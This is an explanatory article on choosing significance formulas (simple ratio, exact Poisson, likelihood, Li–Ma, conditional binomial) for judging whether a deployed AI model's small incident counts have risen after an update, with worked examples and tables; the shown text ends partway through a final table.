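# Has a deployed AI model's incident rate risen? Choosing a significance formula for small counts

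## What it means to ask whether an incident rate has risen

Developers and regulators count incidents involving deployed AI models, such as harmful outputs, successful jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards), and reported harms. OpenAI, for example, estimates how often a new model will misbehave before releasing it, and can repeat the measurement on real traffic afterwards. When a count goes up, a significance test on the counts helps them judge whether the model has become worse or the increase could be due to chance. The common formulas for this test mostly agree when counts are large, but serious incidents are rare, and the formulas can disagree a lot when counts are small.

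Suppose a model has five recorded incidents in the five months before an update and four in the month after it, with equal use each month. The earlier rate was one incident a month, so the month after the update had four incidents where one was expected. One analyst divides the excess (three) by the square root of the expected number (one), gets 3.00, and reports a three-standard-deviation rise, which chance should produce about once in 740 months. A second analyst calculates how often a process that averages one incident a month yields four or more, and gets about once in 53 months. A third also accounts for the expected number being estimated from only five incidents, and gets a probability of about one in 21, which most people would call a weak signal.

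All three did the arithmetic correctly. *Evaluation of three methods for calculating statistical significance*, a physics paper by Cousins, Linnemann and Tucker, tabulates the same counts, four in one period and five in a baseline period five times as long, and gives 3.00, 2.08 and 1.66 standard deviations for the three calculations.

### Incidents, exposure and rate

An incident here is one recorded event of the kind under study. That kind must be defined the same way before and after the update, which is hard to do in practice. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) suggests writing the question in a fixed form: among these subjects, with this opportunity for harm, how many countable harms occur per period? For the running case, the question might be, "Among conversations in which users ask the model for medical advice, how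 many contain a dangerous answer per month?" The paper also notes that the EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" leaves out many harms that common sense would include, so a count of legally reportable incidents and a count of user complaints can move differently for the same model.

Mengesha and colleagues describe exposure as "the opportunity for harm to occur". It can be conversations, test hours, miles driven or months of equal use. The rate is incidents divided by exposure. The baseline, b, is the number of incidents expected in the new period if the rate has not changed. The number that occurred is n, and the excess, s, is n − b. In the running case, b = 1, n = 4 and s = 3.

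That example depends on equal use each month. If use doubled after the update, the expected number of incidents would be two, not one, and a process that averages two a month yields four or more in about one month in seven, which is too often to justify an alarm. A month with twice the use and an unchanged rate has the same distribution of counts as a month with the same use and a doubled rate, so no formula can distinguish them from the count alone. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) make this point about self-driving cars in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*. A fleet that drives more miles has more chances to crash, and the crash reports that the US road-safety regulator collects are not adjusted for exposure.

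For AI use in general, the incident count may be rising while the rate falls. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) compares an index of AI incidents with an index of AI use and concludes that use is growing substantially faster. The paper acknowledges that the incident index is poor because it mixes actual harms with thwarted misuse and lawsuits. Use still grew faster in the paper's sensitivity tests, but the estimated size of the difference is unreliable. A burst of press attention can also raise the number of recorded incidents while use and harm per use stay flat.

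When nobody publishes the exposure, analysts use proxies. For self-driving cars, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) uses autonomous miles driven in California, which is close to the true exposure. For deepfakes, it uses the number of users who have starred the main open-source tools on the code-sharing site GitHub, which is probably a loose proxy. The paper also corrects for reporting delays of days to months. In the running case, the month after the update is the most recent one, so late reports could still raise its count from four incidents to five.

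### Where the Poisson distribution comes from

Suppose a model has N conversations in a month, each with the same small probability q of an incident, and no incident affects the chance of another. The expected number of incidents is λ = Nq. The probability of a month with no incidents is (1 − q)^N = (1 − λ/N)^N, which approaches e^(−λ) as N grows and λ stays fixed.

The remaining probabilities follow from that one. The probability of k + 1 incidents, divided by the probability of k, is (N − k)/(k + 1) × q/(1 − q). When N is huge and q tiny this is practically λ/(k + 1). So one incident has probability λe^(−λ), two have λ²e^(−λ)/2, and in general

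P(k) = λ^k e^(−λ) / k!

This is the Poisson distribution. It depends on N and q only through their product, λ, which is convenient because an analyst rarely knows q. The mean is λ. The variance before taking the limit is Nq(1 − q), which also approaches λ, so the standard deviation is √λ, which is where the square root in the first analyst's calculation comes from.

The table has the probabilities for monthly means of one, two and three incidents.

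| Incidents in the month | Mean 1 | Mean 2 | Mean 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.368 | 0.135 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.271 | 0.149 |
| 2 | 0.184 | 0.271 | 0.224 |
| 3 | 0.061 | 0.180 | 0.224 |
| 4 or more | 0.019 | 0.143 | 0.353 |

Monthly incident counts vary even when the underlying rate is constant. With a mean of one incident per month, more than a third of months have no incidents and about a quarter have two or more. The distribution is also lopsided, since a count can't go below zero but can be well above the mean.

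The derivation assumed, falsely, that every conversation carries the same risk. This matters less than it seems to, because a theorem of Lucien Le Cam covers unequal risks. If the individual probabilities are q₁, q₂ and so on, the Poisson probability of any set of outcomes is off by at most the sum of their squares. For example, if all the risk sits in 1,000 conversations with a one-in-a-thousand chance each, the mean is still one and the error is at most 0.001.

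The Poisson model needs a constant rate per unit of exposure, so the mix of conversations has to stay roughly the same. If the update coincides with the arrival of a new group of users who ask riskier questions, the rate goes up even if the model behaves as it always did. A test could then correctly detect a rise that the update didn't cause. The incidents also have to be independent. When one user posts a working jailbreak on a forum and fifty others copy it, the fifty-one incidents are closer to one event than to fifty-one, and counts then vary more than √λ allows, which is called overdispersion. Finally, the exposure has to be known, for the reasons above.

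### p-values, Z and the two ways to be wrong

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the rate has not risen. For the second analyst, this is the probability of four or more incidents from a Poisson distribution with mean one, which is 0.019.

Physicists usually convert p into a number of standard deviations, Z. Cowan and Gross (2009), in *Discussion and guidelines on significance*, define Z as the point on a standard normal curve with an area of p to its right. Z = 1.645 corresponds to p = 0.05, and Z = 3 to p = 0.00135. In particle physics, Z = 3 conventionally counts as "evidence" and Z = 5, or p = 2.87 × 10⁻⁷, as a discovery. The definition is one-sided because the question is only whether the rate has risen. The familiar 5% cutoff of 1.96 is for a two-sided test, which also counts falls.

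A decision rule can raise a false alarm when the rate has not changed, or it can miss a real rise. Suppose the true baseline is one incident a month and a developer reports a rise whenever p is at most 0.05. At that baseline, the probability of three or more incidents in a month is 0.080 and the probability of four or more is 0.019, so the developer reports a rise only when there are at least four. The false-alarm rate is therefore 1.9% rather than 5%, because incident counts are whole numbers. If an update doubles the rate, the rule misses the rise in the first month 86% of the time, and if the update triples it, 65% of the time (last row of the table). When the baseline is this low, a month without an alarm is very weak evidence that the update did not raise the rate.

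The p-value is not the probability that the rate is unchanged. Suppose that of 1,000 updates, 900 leave the incident rate at one a month and 100 triple it. The rule above raises about 17 false alarms and about 35 correct ones, so roughly a third of the alarms are false, although each has a p-value of 0.019 or less. If fewer updates were bad, a larger share of the alarms would be false, and we cannot tell from the count how many updates are bad.

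This misreading of p-values is common. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found it in every group, including people with substantial statistical training. Even *Analysis Methods for Results in Gamma-Ray Astronomy* (Li and Ma, 1983), whose formula for comparing two counts is still widely used, incorrectly describes 1 − p as "the probability that a real source exists". This error does not affect the formula itself.

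A small p-value also doesn't mean a large rise. With 10,000 incidents expected and 10,300 observed, the excess is again three standard deviations, but the rate has risen by only 3%. In the running case, the same excess of 3.00 standard deviations corresponds to an apparent quadrupling. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), which gives the American Statistical Association's position, says that any effect, however tiny, can produce a small p-value given enough data, and that large effects can produce unimpressive ones when data are scarce. It also says that a p-value near 0.05, taken alone, is only weak evidence against the hypothesis of no change. The third analyst's one in 21 is such a value (p = 0.048). A regulator with a cutoff of 0.05 would call the running case a rise on all three calculations, but one with a cutoff of 0.01 would do so only on the first.

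### The same problem in physics

The formulas in this dispute come largely from people who look for faint sources of radiation. In the typical observation Li and Ma describe, a detector points at a suspected source for some time and counts photons, then points at an empty patch of sky and counts again to measure the background that would be there anyway. If the first count is higher than expected from the background alone, the astronomer has to decide whether the excess comes from a real source or a chance fluctuation.

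Incident counts pose the same problem, with incidents in place of photons, the month after the update in place of the suspected source, and the five months before it in place of the empty sky. The exposure ratio τ, baseline exposure divided by new exposure, is 5. (Li and Ma use its inverse, α, here 0.2.) Particle physicists also face this problem when they count collisions in a region where a new particle might appear and estimate the background from neighbouring regions. Linnemann's *Measures of Significance in HEP and Astrophysics* reports that gamma-ray astronomers preferred quick formulas that give Z directly, while particle physicists computed a probability and converted it to Z. Its table also includes the four-against-five case, labelled as artificial.

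Li and Ma wrote that astronomers had often overestimated the significance of their published detections because they used incorrect methods. They cite a 1973 reanalysis in which a very large number of reported gamma-ray sources could reasonably have been background fluctuations.

The same mathematics applies to AI incidents, but its assumptions need more checking than they do in astronomy. An astronomer usually knows the exposure ratio from a clock and can observe the empty sky again as often as needed. A developer has to estimate how much people used the model and for what, and cannot easily rerun last spring's usage on this autumn's model.

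### Known baseline, estimated baseline, window chosen afterwards

The appropriate calculation depends on how the analyst arrived at the baseline and the time window. For example, a developer with logs from hundreds of comparable months knows the baseline almost exactly and can treat b as a fixed number, so only the new count is subject to chance variation. The exact Poisson test, which the second analyst used, fits that situation.

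More often the baseline is also a small count. Five incidents in five months suggest a rate of one a month, but a model with a true rate of 1.6 a month would produce five or fewer in five months about 19% of the time. The probability of four or more incidents in the next month is 0.079 at that rate, compared with 0.019 at one a month. Li and Ma called the unknown background "a basic difficulty" of their field. The third analyst's calculation, the conditional binomial test, accounts for this uncertainty by computing the probability that four or more of the nine incidents would fall in one particular month out of six.

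The calculation also changes if somebody notices a bad month first and tests it afterwards. With a steady mean of one incident a month, a given month has four or more incidents only about 2% of the time, but about one year in five contains at least one such month. An analyst who picks the worst month of the year and computes p = 0.019 is using a probability that applies only to a month chosen in advance.

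In the running case, the date of the update sets the start of the new period, so the case belongs with the estimated baselines, provided that nobody chose the other details to suit the result. Those details include the length of the new period, the number of earlier months in the baseline, and the definition of an incident. Wasserstein and Lazar ask researchers to disclose such choices and every analysis they ran, because a reader who sees only the final p-value cannot tell a planned comparison from the most striking of twenty.

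## When the baseline is known: the simple ratio and the Poisson formulas compared

Suppose the developer in the running case has enough earlier logs to treat the baseline as known, with b = 1 and a new count of n = 4. The simple ratio, the Poisson likelihood formula and the exact Poisson test all measure how surprising that count is. For a fixed baseline, all three increase with n, so five incidents are stronger evidence than four whichever one the developer uses. But they give different values for the strength of that evidence, so the number of incidents needed to raise an alarm depends on the choice of formula.

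### The simple ratio

If the rate has not changed, n has mean b and standard deviation √b. When b is large, the Poisson distribution looks much like a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives

Z = (n − b)/√b = s/√b

Factories have long used the same rule in the c chart, which tracks the number of defects per inspection period. In Iowa State University's *IE 361 Module 30* (2015), a set of course slides on quality control, the chart's upper limit is λ + 3√λ, where λ is the standard mean. This is the simple ratio with a threshold of three. With a mean of two defects, the limit is 6.24, so seven defects trigger an alarm. A Poisson count with mean two reaches seven about once in 221 periods, whereas the normal curve implies once in 740. Black (2012), in *An Economic Alternative to the c Chart*, objects that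 the normal approximation is of little use for small counts and that false alarms don't divide evenly between the upper and lower limits. In this example the lower limit is negative, so every false alarm comes from a count above the upper limit.

*Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016) points out that a Poisson distribution resembles a normal one better in the middle than in the tails. A test for a rise depends on the upper tail, where the approximation fails. For example, if a kind of incident happens once in a hundred months on average, then b = 0.01, and the probability of at least one in a given month is 1 − e^(−0.01), or about 0.01. If one occurs, the simple ratio is 0.99/0.1 = 9.9 standard deviations, which on a normal curve has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻²³. The ratio therefore makes a result with a one-in-a-hundred chance look practically impossible. The most serious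 kinds of incident are the ones likely to have baselines this low.

### The Poisson likelihood formula

The likelihood formula compares the probability of the observed count under the old rate with its probability under the best-fitting rate. With n fixed and λ varying, the Poisson probability L(λ) = λⁿ e^(−λ) / n! is the likelihood, and it is highest at λ = n. In the running case, the observed count has a probability of 0.195 if the mean is four and 0.0153 if the mean is one, so it is about 13 times as probable under the best-fitting rate as under the old one.

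To turn that into a significance, take the ratio of the two likelihoods, L(b)/L(n) = (b/n)ⁿ e^(n−b), and multiply its logarithm by −2:

q = 2[n ln(n/b) − (n − b)]

A theorem published by Samuel Wilks in 1938 implies that q follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom if the rate has not changed and the expected count is large. The square of a standard normal variable has the same distribution, so √q can be read as a number of standard deviations.

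This is because the logarithm of a likelihood is close to a parabola near its peak. For a normal distribution it is exactly a parabola, and q equals the squared distance between the estimate and the hypothesis, measured in standard deviations. *Asymptotic formulae for likelihood-based tests of new physics* (Cowan, Cranmer and colleagues, 2010) starts from Abraham Wald's version of this result, in which q differs from the squared distance by a term that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size and is not small with four incidents.

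A count below the baseline is no evidence of a rise, so q is set to zero there. With a large baseline this happens about half the time when nothing has changed. The p-value is therefore half of what a chi-square table gives, which is the one-sided normal area beyond √q, and

Z = √(2[n ln(n/b) − (n − b)]) for n above b.

For four incidents against one, Z = √(2[4 ln 4 − 3]) = 2.26.

The square of the simple ratio, (n − b)²/b, is Pearson's chi-square statistic for a single count. This statistic and the likelihood ratio both approach a chi-square distribution as counts grow, but the likelihood ratio does so faster and generally gives the more accurate p-value, according to the Particle Data Group's *Statistics* (2026), a standard reference chapter for particle physicists.

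### The exact Poisson test

The exact test adds up the Poisson probabilities directly:

p = P(N ≥ n) = 1 − e^(−b)(1 + b + b²/2! + … + b^(n−1)/(n−1)!)

In the running example, this is 1 − e^(−1)(1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6) = 0.019, the second analyst's figure, or Z = 2.08. A spreadsheet can calculate it in one cell as one minus the cumulative Poisson probability of n − 1. Entering n instead of n − 1 leaves out the probability of exactly n incidents and gives 0.0037, about a fifth of the correct value.

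Cowan and Gross give an equivalent form in which p is the probability that a chi-square variable with 2n degrees of freedom falls below 2b. The forms are equivalent because the period contains at least n incidents if and only if the nth incident arrives before the period ends. Twice the waiting time for the nth incident, in units of the average gap between incidents, has that chi-square distribution.

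The exact test and the likelihood test are the same test. Above the baseline, q rises with n, so "q at least as large as observed" and "n at least as large as observed" describe the same outcomes. The likelihood formula differs only in using Wilks's theorem to approximate their probability. The simple ratio also approximates it, but less accurately. When the baseline is known, we can calculate p = P(N ≥ n) exactly and check both formulas against it.

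Canonero and Cowan (2026) explain in *Discovery Sensitivity for a Counting Experiment with Background Uncertainty* why the likelihood formula tends to give too high a Z. It treats the count as continuous, and a smooth curve drawn through the steps of a discrete distribution passes through the middle of each step. The formula therefore approximates the "mid-p-value", P(N > n) + ½P(N = n), which includes only half the probability of the observed count. For four incidents when one is expected, the mid-p-value is 0.0113. The likelihood formula gives a Z of 2.26, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.0120, close to the mid-p-value and well below the conventional p-value of 0.019.

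Their remedy has two parts. One is a correction to √q for small samples, from the statistician Ole Barndorff-Nielsen:

Z* = √q + (1/√q) ln(u/√q), where u = √n ln(n/b).

The other is to replace n with n − ½ throughout. In the running example, the two together give 2.04, against an exact 2.08. Each does poorly alone. The small-sample correction gives 2.35, which is worse than the uncorrected 2.26, and the half-step gives 1.94. The exact sum is easy to compute when the baseline is known and the count is a whole number, so the corrected formula isn't much needed there. It is more useful for planning, where the expected count can be a fraction.

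Epidemiologists have the same problem when they compare observed deaths or illnesses with the number expected from national rates, and they tend to use exact methods. *Association between radiotherapy laterality and cardiovascular disease mortality in male breast cancer* uses exact Poisson confidence intervals because they are more accurate than a log-normal approximation, particularly for groups with few deaths. *A novel approach for geographical risk mapping of morbidity and mortality rates*, a study of an Italian valley, uses the mid-p version of the exact test with a cutoff of 0.05. An incident report should include which version was used, since the standard and mid-p p-values can fall on opposite sides of a cutoff when counts are small.

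### Where the verdicts differ

The table shows the results of all three methods for four cases. The last column gives the exact p-value in standard deviations, so it can be compared with the results of the other two formulas.

| Baseline b | Observed n | Simple ratio | Likelihood Z | Exact p | Exact p as Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 2.85 | 1.67 | 0.095 | 1.31 |
| 1 | 4 | 3.00 | 2.26 | 0.019 | 2.08 |
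| 2 | 5 | 2.12 | 1.78 | 0.053 | 1.62 |
| 100 | 130 | 3.00 | 2.87 | 0.0023 | 2.84 |

With a cutoff of 5% (Z = 1.645), both formulas show a rise in the first and third rows, but the exact test does not. In the first row, one incident occurred where 0.1 was expected. The likelihood formula exceeds the cutoff only narrowly, and about one month in ten would have at least one such incident even if the rate had not risen. In the third row, five incidents occurred where two were expected, and the exact test falls just short of the cutoff. The likelihood formula is much more accurate than the simple ratio in both rows, but not accurate enough to settle a close case.

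The running case is significant at 5% by every method, but at 1% (Z = 2.33) only by the simple ratio. In the last row, the rise is significant at 1% by all three methods, but only the simple ratio reaches three standard deviations, and only just.

### Why a large total is not enough

The size of the ratio's error follows from expanding the likelihood formula. Put n = b + s and write x for s/b, the proportional rise. Then

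Z² = 2b[(1 + x) ln(1 + x) − x]

For x below one, ln(1 + x) = x − x²/2 + x³/3 − …, so the bracket becomes x²/2 − x³/6 + …, and

Z² ≈ (s²/b)(1 − x/3)

Taking the square root gives

Z ≈ (s/√b)(1 − s/6b)

The first factor is the simple ratio, and the second is the leading correction. For 130 incidents against 100, s/6b is 0.05, so the correction lowers the ratio from 3.00 to 2.85, close to the full formula's 2.87. In the running case s/b is 3, which is far too large for the expansion, so the full formula is needed.

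The size of the correction depends on the excess s relative to the baseline b, not on the number of incidents. If the count is double the baseline, the likelihood formula gives 88% of the simple ratio, whether the counts are 2 and 1 or 200 and 100. For 200 and 100, the ratio is 10.0 and the likelihood Z is 8.8. Analysts have often used the ratio whenever s + b was large, as Cowan and colleagues note, but it is strictly valid only when s is much smaller than b. In a new period with many incidents, s + b can be large even when s is as big as b or bigger.

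When the threshold is fixed, a larger baseline makes the simple ratio more accurate, because a smaller proportional rise is enough to reach the threshold. If the simple ratio equals R, the expansion gives a likelihood Z that is lower by about R²/(6√b). Keeping that gap below 0.1 requires a baseline of about 20 incidents for a 5% threshold, 225 for three standard deviations, and 1,700 for five. At a given baseline, the gap grows with the square of the threshold.

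### How many incidents it takes to raise an alarm

An analyst who knows the baseline can work out the alarm count in advance, which is the smallest count that is a significant rise under a given method. The next table lists each method's alarm count at the 5% level and at three standard deviations (p = 0.00135).

| Baseline | 5%: ratio | 5%: likelihood | 5%: exact | Z = 3: ratio | Z = 3: likelihood | Z = 3: exact |
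|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 14 |
| 10 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 20 | 21 | 22 |
| 100 | 117 | 117 | 118 | 130 | 132 | 132 |

At the 5% level, the simple ratio raises the alarm one incident earlier than the exact test in six of the seven rows, and at the same count in the other. One incident hardly matters when the baseline is 100, but it can matter a great deal when the baseline is 0.1, because the simple ratio raises the alarm at the first incident and the exact test does so only at the second.

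At three standard deviations, the ratio still reaches the threshold only one or two incidents before the exact test. That small difference in the count makes a large difference in p, because each extra incident is much less probable than the last. With a baseline of one incident a month, the ratio gives three standard deviations at four incidents, but chance alone produces four or more about 14 times as often as three standard deviations implies. The ratio reaches five standard deviations at six incidents, and the exact test at ten. If the rate hasn't changed, six or more incidents occur in about one month in 1,700. Five standard deviations implies one in 3.5 million, so the ratio understates the probability by a factor of about 2,000.

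So an analyst who sets a very strict threshold but uses the simple ratio gets much less protection against false alarms than intended. The likelihood formula mostly avoids this. In the table, it is never more than one incident away from the exact test, and with a baseline of one, both require ten incidents to reach five standard deviations.

### Planning how long to watch

All of this concerns a count that has already come in. Before a release, a developer may want to know how much evidence a given rise would produce. For this purpose Cowan and colleagues replace the observed n with its expected value, s + b, where s is now the excess that the developer wants to be able to detect:

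Z = √(2[(s + b) ln(1 + s/b) − s])

This calculation uses artificial data called the "Asimov data set", after an Isaac Asimov story in which a single representative voter replaces the whole electorate. The algebra is the same as before, so the two formulas give the same number when s is the observed excess, and they are easy to confuse. The planning version estimates the median significance over many repetitions. Even if the rise is exactly as large as assumed, about half of real results will be lower than this estimate, often by a whole standard deviation.

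Suppose the baseline is one incident a month and the developer wants to detect a tripling, so s = 2. For one month of observation, the simple ratio gives an expected significance of 2.00 standard deviations and the Asimov version gives 1.61. Both grow with the square root of the observation time. The developer would need to watch for 2.25 months according to the ratio, or about 3.5 months according to the Asimov version, to have roughly an even chance of reaching three standard deviations. Relying on the ratio would therefore mean stopping about five weeks too early.

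Cowan and colleagues compared both formulas with exact medians for expected excesses s of 2, 5 and 10. The Asimov formula was much closer to the exact values wherever s was not small compared with b, but it is still somewhat optimistic. Bhattiprolu, Martin and Wells (2020) found in *Criteria for projected discovery and exclusion sensitivities of counting experiments* that its values lie near the upper edge of the exact medians, which follow a sawtooth pattern because counts are whole numbers.

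Because of the sawtooth, the median significance can rise with the baseline, even though a higher, noisier baseline should make the same excess harder to detect. With an expected excess of three and a baseline of 1.6, the median count is four and the exact significance is 1.41. If the baseline rises to 1.7, the median count becomes five and the significance 1.89. Bhattiprolu and colleagues therefore recommend an "exact Asimov significance". It writes the exact p-value as an incomplete gamma function, which accepts fractional counts, and uses the expected count, s + b, in place of the observed count. The result falls smoothly as the baseline rises. For the tripling example, it gives 1.40 after one month, compared with 1.61 from the Asimov formula.

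The ratio is a particularly bad guide when a planner uses it to decide what to count. *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* describes selection rules so strict that they remove almost all the background and almost all the signal. It gives a ratio of 10 for an expected signal of 10⁻² and a background of 10⁻⁴. The correct ratio is 1, but a background of 10⁻⁶ would make it 10, and the argument would still hold. A developer could make the same mistake by defining an incident so narrowly that one is expected every million months normally and every hundred months after a bad update. The month after a bad update would then have a 99% chance of containing no incidents, yet the ratio gives ten standard deviations, while the Asimov formula gives 0.4.

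### What can be said for the simple ratio

The ratio is quick to calculate, and anyone can check it in their head. It always rises with the count when the baseline is fixed, so it ranks months correctly for a single kind of incident with steady exposure. Linnemann does not recommend the ratio, but says it is "mostly monotonic in the true significance" when used to compare selection rules whose counts differ by at most a factor of ten. It may be enough for a team that only wants to decide which of several similar alerts to read first.

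That defence fails when the baselines differ a lot, as they do on a dashboard that covers both rude answers and instructions for weapons. In the table of four cases, the ratio is much higher for one incident against a baseline of 0.1 (2.85) than for five against two (2.12), but the exact p-values, 0.095 and 0.053, rank five against two as more significant. The ratio is also the same for four against one as for 130 against 100, although the first result is about eight times as likely to arise by chance. Sorting by the ratio moves the rarest categories to the top of the list, often because of a single incident.

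Another quick formula uses the square root of the count. *Inference for bounded parameters* notes that the square root of a Poisson count is roughly normal with a standard deviation of ½, whatever the mean. This is because a change of √b in the count, one standard deviation, changes its square root by about ½. So 2(√n − √b) is also an approximate Z, and it is as easy to calculate as the ratio. For the four cases it gives 1.37, 2.00, 1.64 and 2.80, compared with exact values of 1.31, 2.08, 1.62 and 2.84. It is closer than the likelihood formula in the first three cases and very slightly further off in the last. For larger Z values it becomes too cautious. Ten incidents against an expected one give 4.32, while the exact value is 5.18. But for a mental check around the 5% level, there seems to be little reason to prefer the ratio.

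Some analysts divide by the square root of the observed count instead. Zhu (2008), in *On Statistical Significance of Signal*, lists s/√b, s/√n, √n − √b and the exact Poisson calculation among the definitions used, and warns that the same number of standard deviations can mean different things in different papers. Zhu's own proposal, for example, converts p to Z with a two-sided rule, so the running case's p of 0.019 becomes 2.35 standard deviations instead of 2.08.

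For the running case s/√n is 3/2 = 1.50, but √n is the wrong denominator for this test. It estimates how much the count would vary if the new rate were four a month, which is useful for putting an error bar on the rise (an excess of three, give or take two). A p-value requires the variation expected if the rate were still one a month, which is √b. The difference is clearest when the baseline is tiny. Since s can't exceed n, s/√n can't exceed √n, so four incidents can never give more than 2.00. If the baseline were one incident in a thousand months, the probability of four in a single month would be about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, but s/√n would still be just under two standard deviations.

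## When the baseline is itself a count

So far we have treated b = 1 as known. In the running case it is an estimate from five incidents in five months, which adds a second source of chance variation. If the true rate is one a month, the five-month count has a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.2, so the estimated monthly rate is typically off by about 0.45.

If m incidents occurred in the baseline period, the estimated baseline is m/τ (here 5/5 = 1), and the excess is n − m/τ.

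### A factor that does not shrink

Suppose the rate has not changed and the new period has a true mean of b. The new count n then has variance b. The baseline count m has mean and variance τb, and dividing a count by τ divides its variance by τ², so m/τ has variance b/τ. The two periods are independent, so the variances add:

Variance of (n − m/τ) = b + b/τ = b(1 + 1/τ)

Li and Ma give the same expression in terms of α. The simple ratio divides by √b instead of √b × √(1 + 1/τ), so it is too big by a factor of √(1 + 1/τ). This factor is 1.10 when the baseline is five times as long as the new period, and 1.41 when they are the same length.

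The error from treating the baseline count as exact depends only on the exposure ratio, so a hundred times as many incidents in both periods would not change it. The error in the previous section came from the lopsided shape of the Poisson distribution and shrank as the baseline grew. Cousins and colleagues tabulate a physics result with 498,426 events against a baseline of 493,434, with equal exposure. The simple ratio gives 7.11 and the exact Poisson test with b fixed gives 7.09, but a test that allows for uncertainty in both counts gives 5.01. With equal periods and large counts, a result reported as three standard deviations is really 2.12. Chance produces a result at least that large about once in 59 comparisons, rather than once in 740.

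A longer baseline fixes this by bringing the factor closer to one. The factor is within 5% of one at τ = 10 and within 1% at τ = 50. The error is largest when the baseline is shorter than the new period, as when a developer compares a small pilot with a full launch. Cousins and colleagues give an example with 10 events in the baseline and 200 in a new period with ten times the exposure, where the simple ratio is 10.00 instead of the correct 2.20.

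Dividing by the missing factor helps the running case only a little, from 3.00 to 2.74. It also wastes information. If the rate has not changed, all nine incidents bear on it, and the best estimate is 9/6 = 1.5 a month, not one. Li and Ma use this pooled estimate in one of their formulas, which simplifies to

Z = (n − m/τ) / √((n + m)/τ)

and gives 2.24 for the running case. But this is still a normal approximation, and they recommend it only when both counts are above about ten. Four and five are not.

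### The conditional binomial test

Przyborowski and Wilenski published an exact solution in 1940. The probability of any pair of counts depends on the true rate, which is unknown. Their method removes that rate from the problem by treating the total number of incidents as fixed and calculating the probability of each possible split between the periods.

If the rate has not changed, the new period has mean b and the baseline period τb, and the probability of the two counts together is

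e^(−b) bⁿ/n! × e^(−τb) (τb)^m/m!

The total N = n + m is also a Poisson count, with mean (1 + τ)b, so its probability is

e^(−(1+τ)b) ((1 + τ)b)^N / N!

Dividing the first by the second gives the probability of the split, given the total. The exponentials cancel, and so does every power of b:

P(n given N) = N!/(n! m!) × (1/(1 + τ))ⁿ × (τ/(1 + τ))^m

This is a binomial distribution. Each of the N incidents falls in the new period with probability 1/(1 + τ), the new period's share of the total exposure. The p-value is the probability that n or more of the N incidents fall in the new period.

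For the running case, this is the third analyst's calculation:

p = Σ, for j from 4 to 9, of C(9, j) (1/6)^j (5/6)^(9−j) = 0.048

or Z = 1.66. A spreadsheet computes it as one minus the cumulative binomial probability of n − 1 successes in n + m trials, with success probability 1/(1 + τ).

The same argument works for any hypothetical change in the rate. *Testing time variability of gamma-ray flux* (2013) uses it to test whether a source's rate has changed by more than a factor β between two observations. If the rate has changed by exactly β, the new period's expected share of incidents is β/(β + τ). A regulator who only cares about increases of more than 50% would use 1.5/6.5 in the running case and get p = 0.13. Although the observed rate quadrupled, tests at 5% in each direction do not reject any factor from 1.02 to about 15.

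Testing for a deficit in the earlier months gives the same p-value as testing for an excess in the last month. Four incidents in the last month and five in the earlier months are equally strong evidence that the last month was bad and that the earlier months were lucky, so we can't tell which from the counts alone.

### The Li–Ma formula

The other standard method extends the previous section's likelihood formula to two counts. It compares the probability of the data under two separate rates with their probability under one shared rate, using the best-fitting rates in each case.

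With separate rates, the best-fitting means are the counts themselves, n and m. With a common rate, they are the pooled estimates, (n + m)/(1 + τ) for the new period and τ(n + m)/(1 + τ) for the baseline. Both pairs of means add up to n + m, so the exponential factors cancel in the ratio of likelihoods, and the factorials cancel as well. The logarithm of the ratio is

n ln[n(1 + τ)/(n + m)] + m ln[m(1 + τ)/(τ(n + m))]

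The model with separate rates has one more free parameter than the model with a common rate, so Wilks's theorem applies as it did for a single count. The square root of twice this logarithm is the Li–Ma formula:

Z = √(2{n ln[n(1 + τ)/(n + m)] + m ln[m(1 + τ)/(τ(n + m))]}) for n above m/τ

For the running case, the common rate implies means of 1.5 and 7.5, against counts of 4 and 5. The formula gives

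Z = √(2[4 ln(24/9) + 5 ln(30/45)]) = √(2[3.92 − 2.03]) = 1.95

The data are 6.7 times as probable under the best-fitting separate rates as under the best-fitting common rate. The ratio was 13 when the baseline was fixed at one a month, so accounting for uncertainty in the baseline roughly halves the ratio.

As the baseline period grows with m/τ fixed at b, the pooled rate approaches b, the second term approaches b − n, and the formula approaches the Poisson likelihood formula.

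### Four results for the running case

The table shows which thresholds the running case passes. It includes a 2.5% column because that is the upper tail of a conventional two-sided 5% test.

| Calculation | Z | p | 5% (1.645) | 2.5% (1.96) | 1% (2.33) | Z = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple ratio | 3.00 | 0.0013 | yes | yes | yes | yes, exactly |
| Exact Poisson test, b fixed at 1 | 2.08 | 0.019 | yes | yes | no | no |
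| Li–Ma formula | 1.95 | 0.026 | yes | no | no | no |
| Conditional binomial test | 1.66 | 0.048 | yes | no | no | no |

The exact Poisson test treats the baseline as known, so it understates the p-value by a factor of 2.5 relative to the binomial test. The Li–Ma significance falls short of the 2.5% threshold by about 0.01 standard deviations, which is less than the error in the Li–Ma approximation at these counts.

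The binomial result is also fragile. If a sixth incident turns up in the earlier months' records, p rises to 0.070 and the result is no longer significant at the 5% level. If a late report instead adds a fifth incident to the new month, p falls to 0.015. One disputed case can affect the result more than the choice between the last two rows.

Every row of the next table has four incidents in the new month and a baseline estimate of one a month, so the simple ratio is always 3.00. Only the length of the record behind the baseline estimate changes.

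| Baseline record | Li–Ma Z | Binomial p | Binomial p as Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 incident in 1 month | 1.39 | 0.188 | 0.89 |
| 5 in 5 months | 1.95 | 0.048 | 1.66 |
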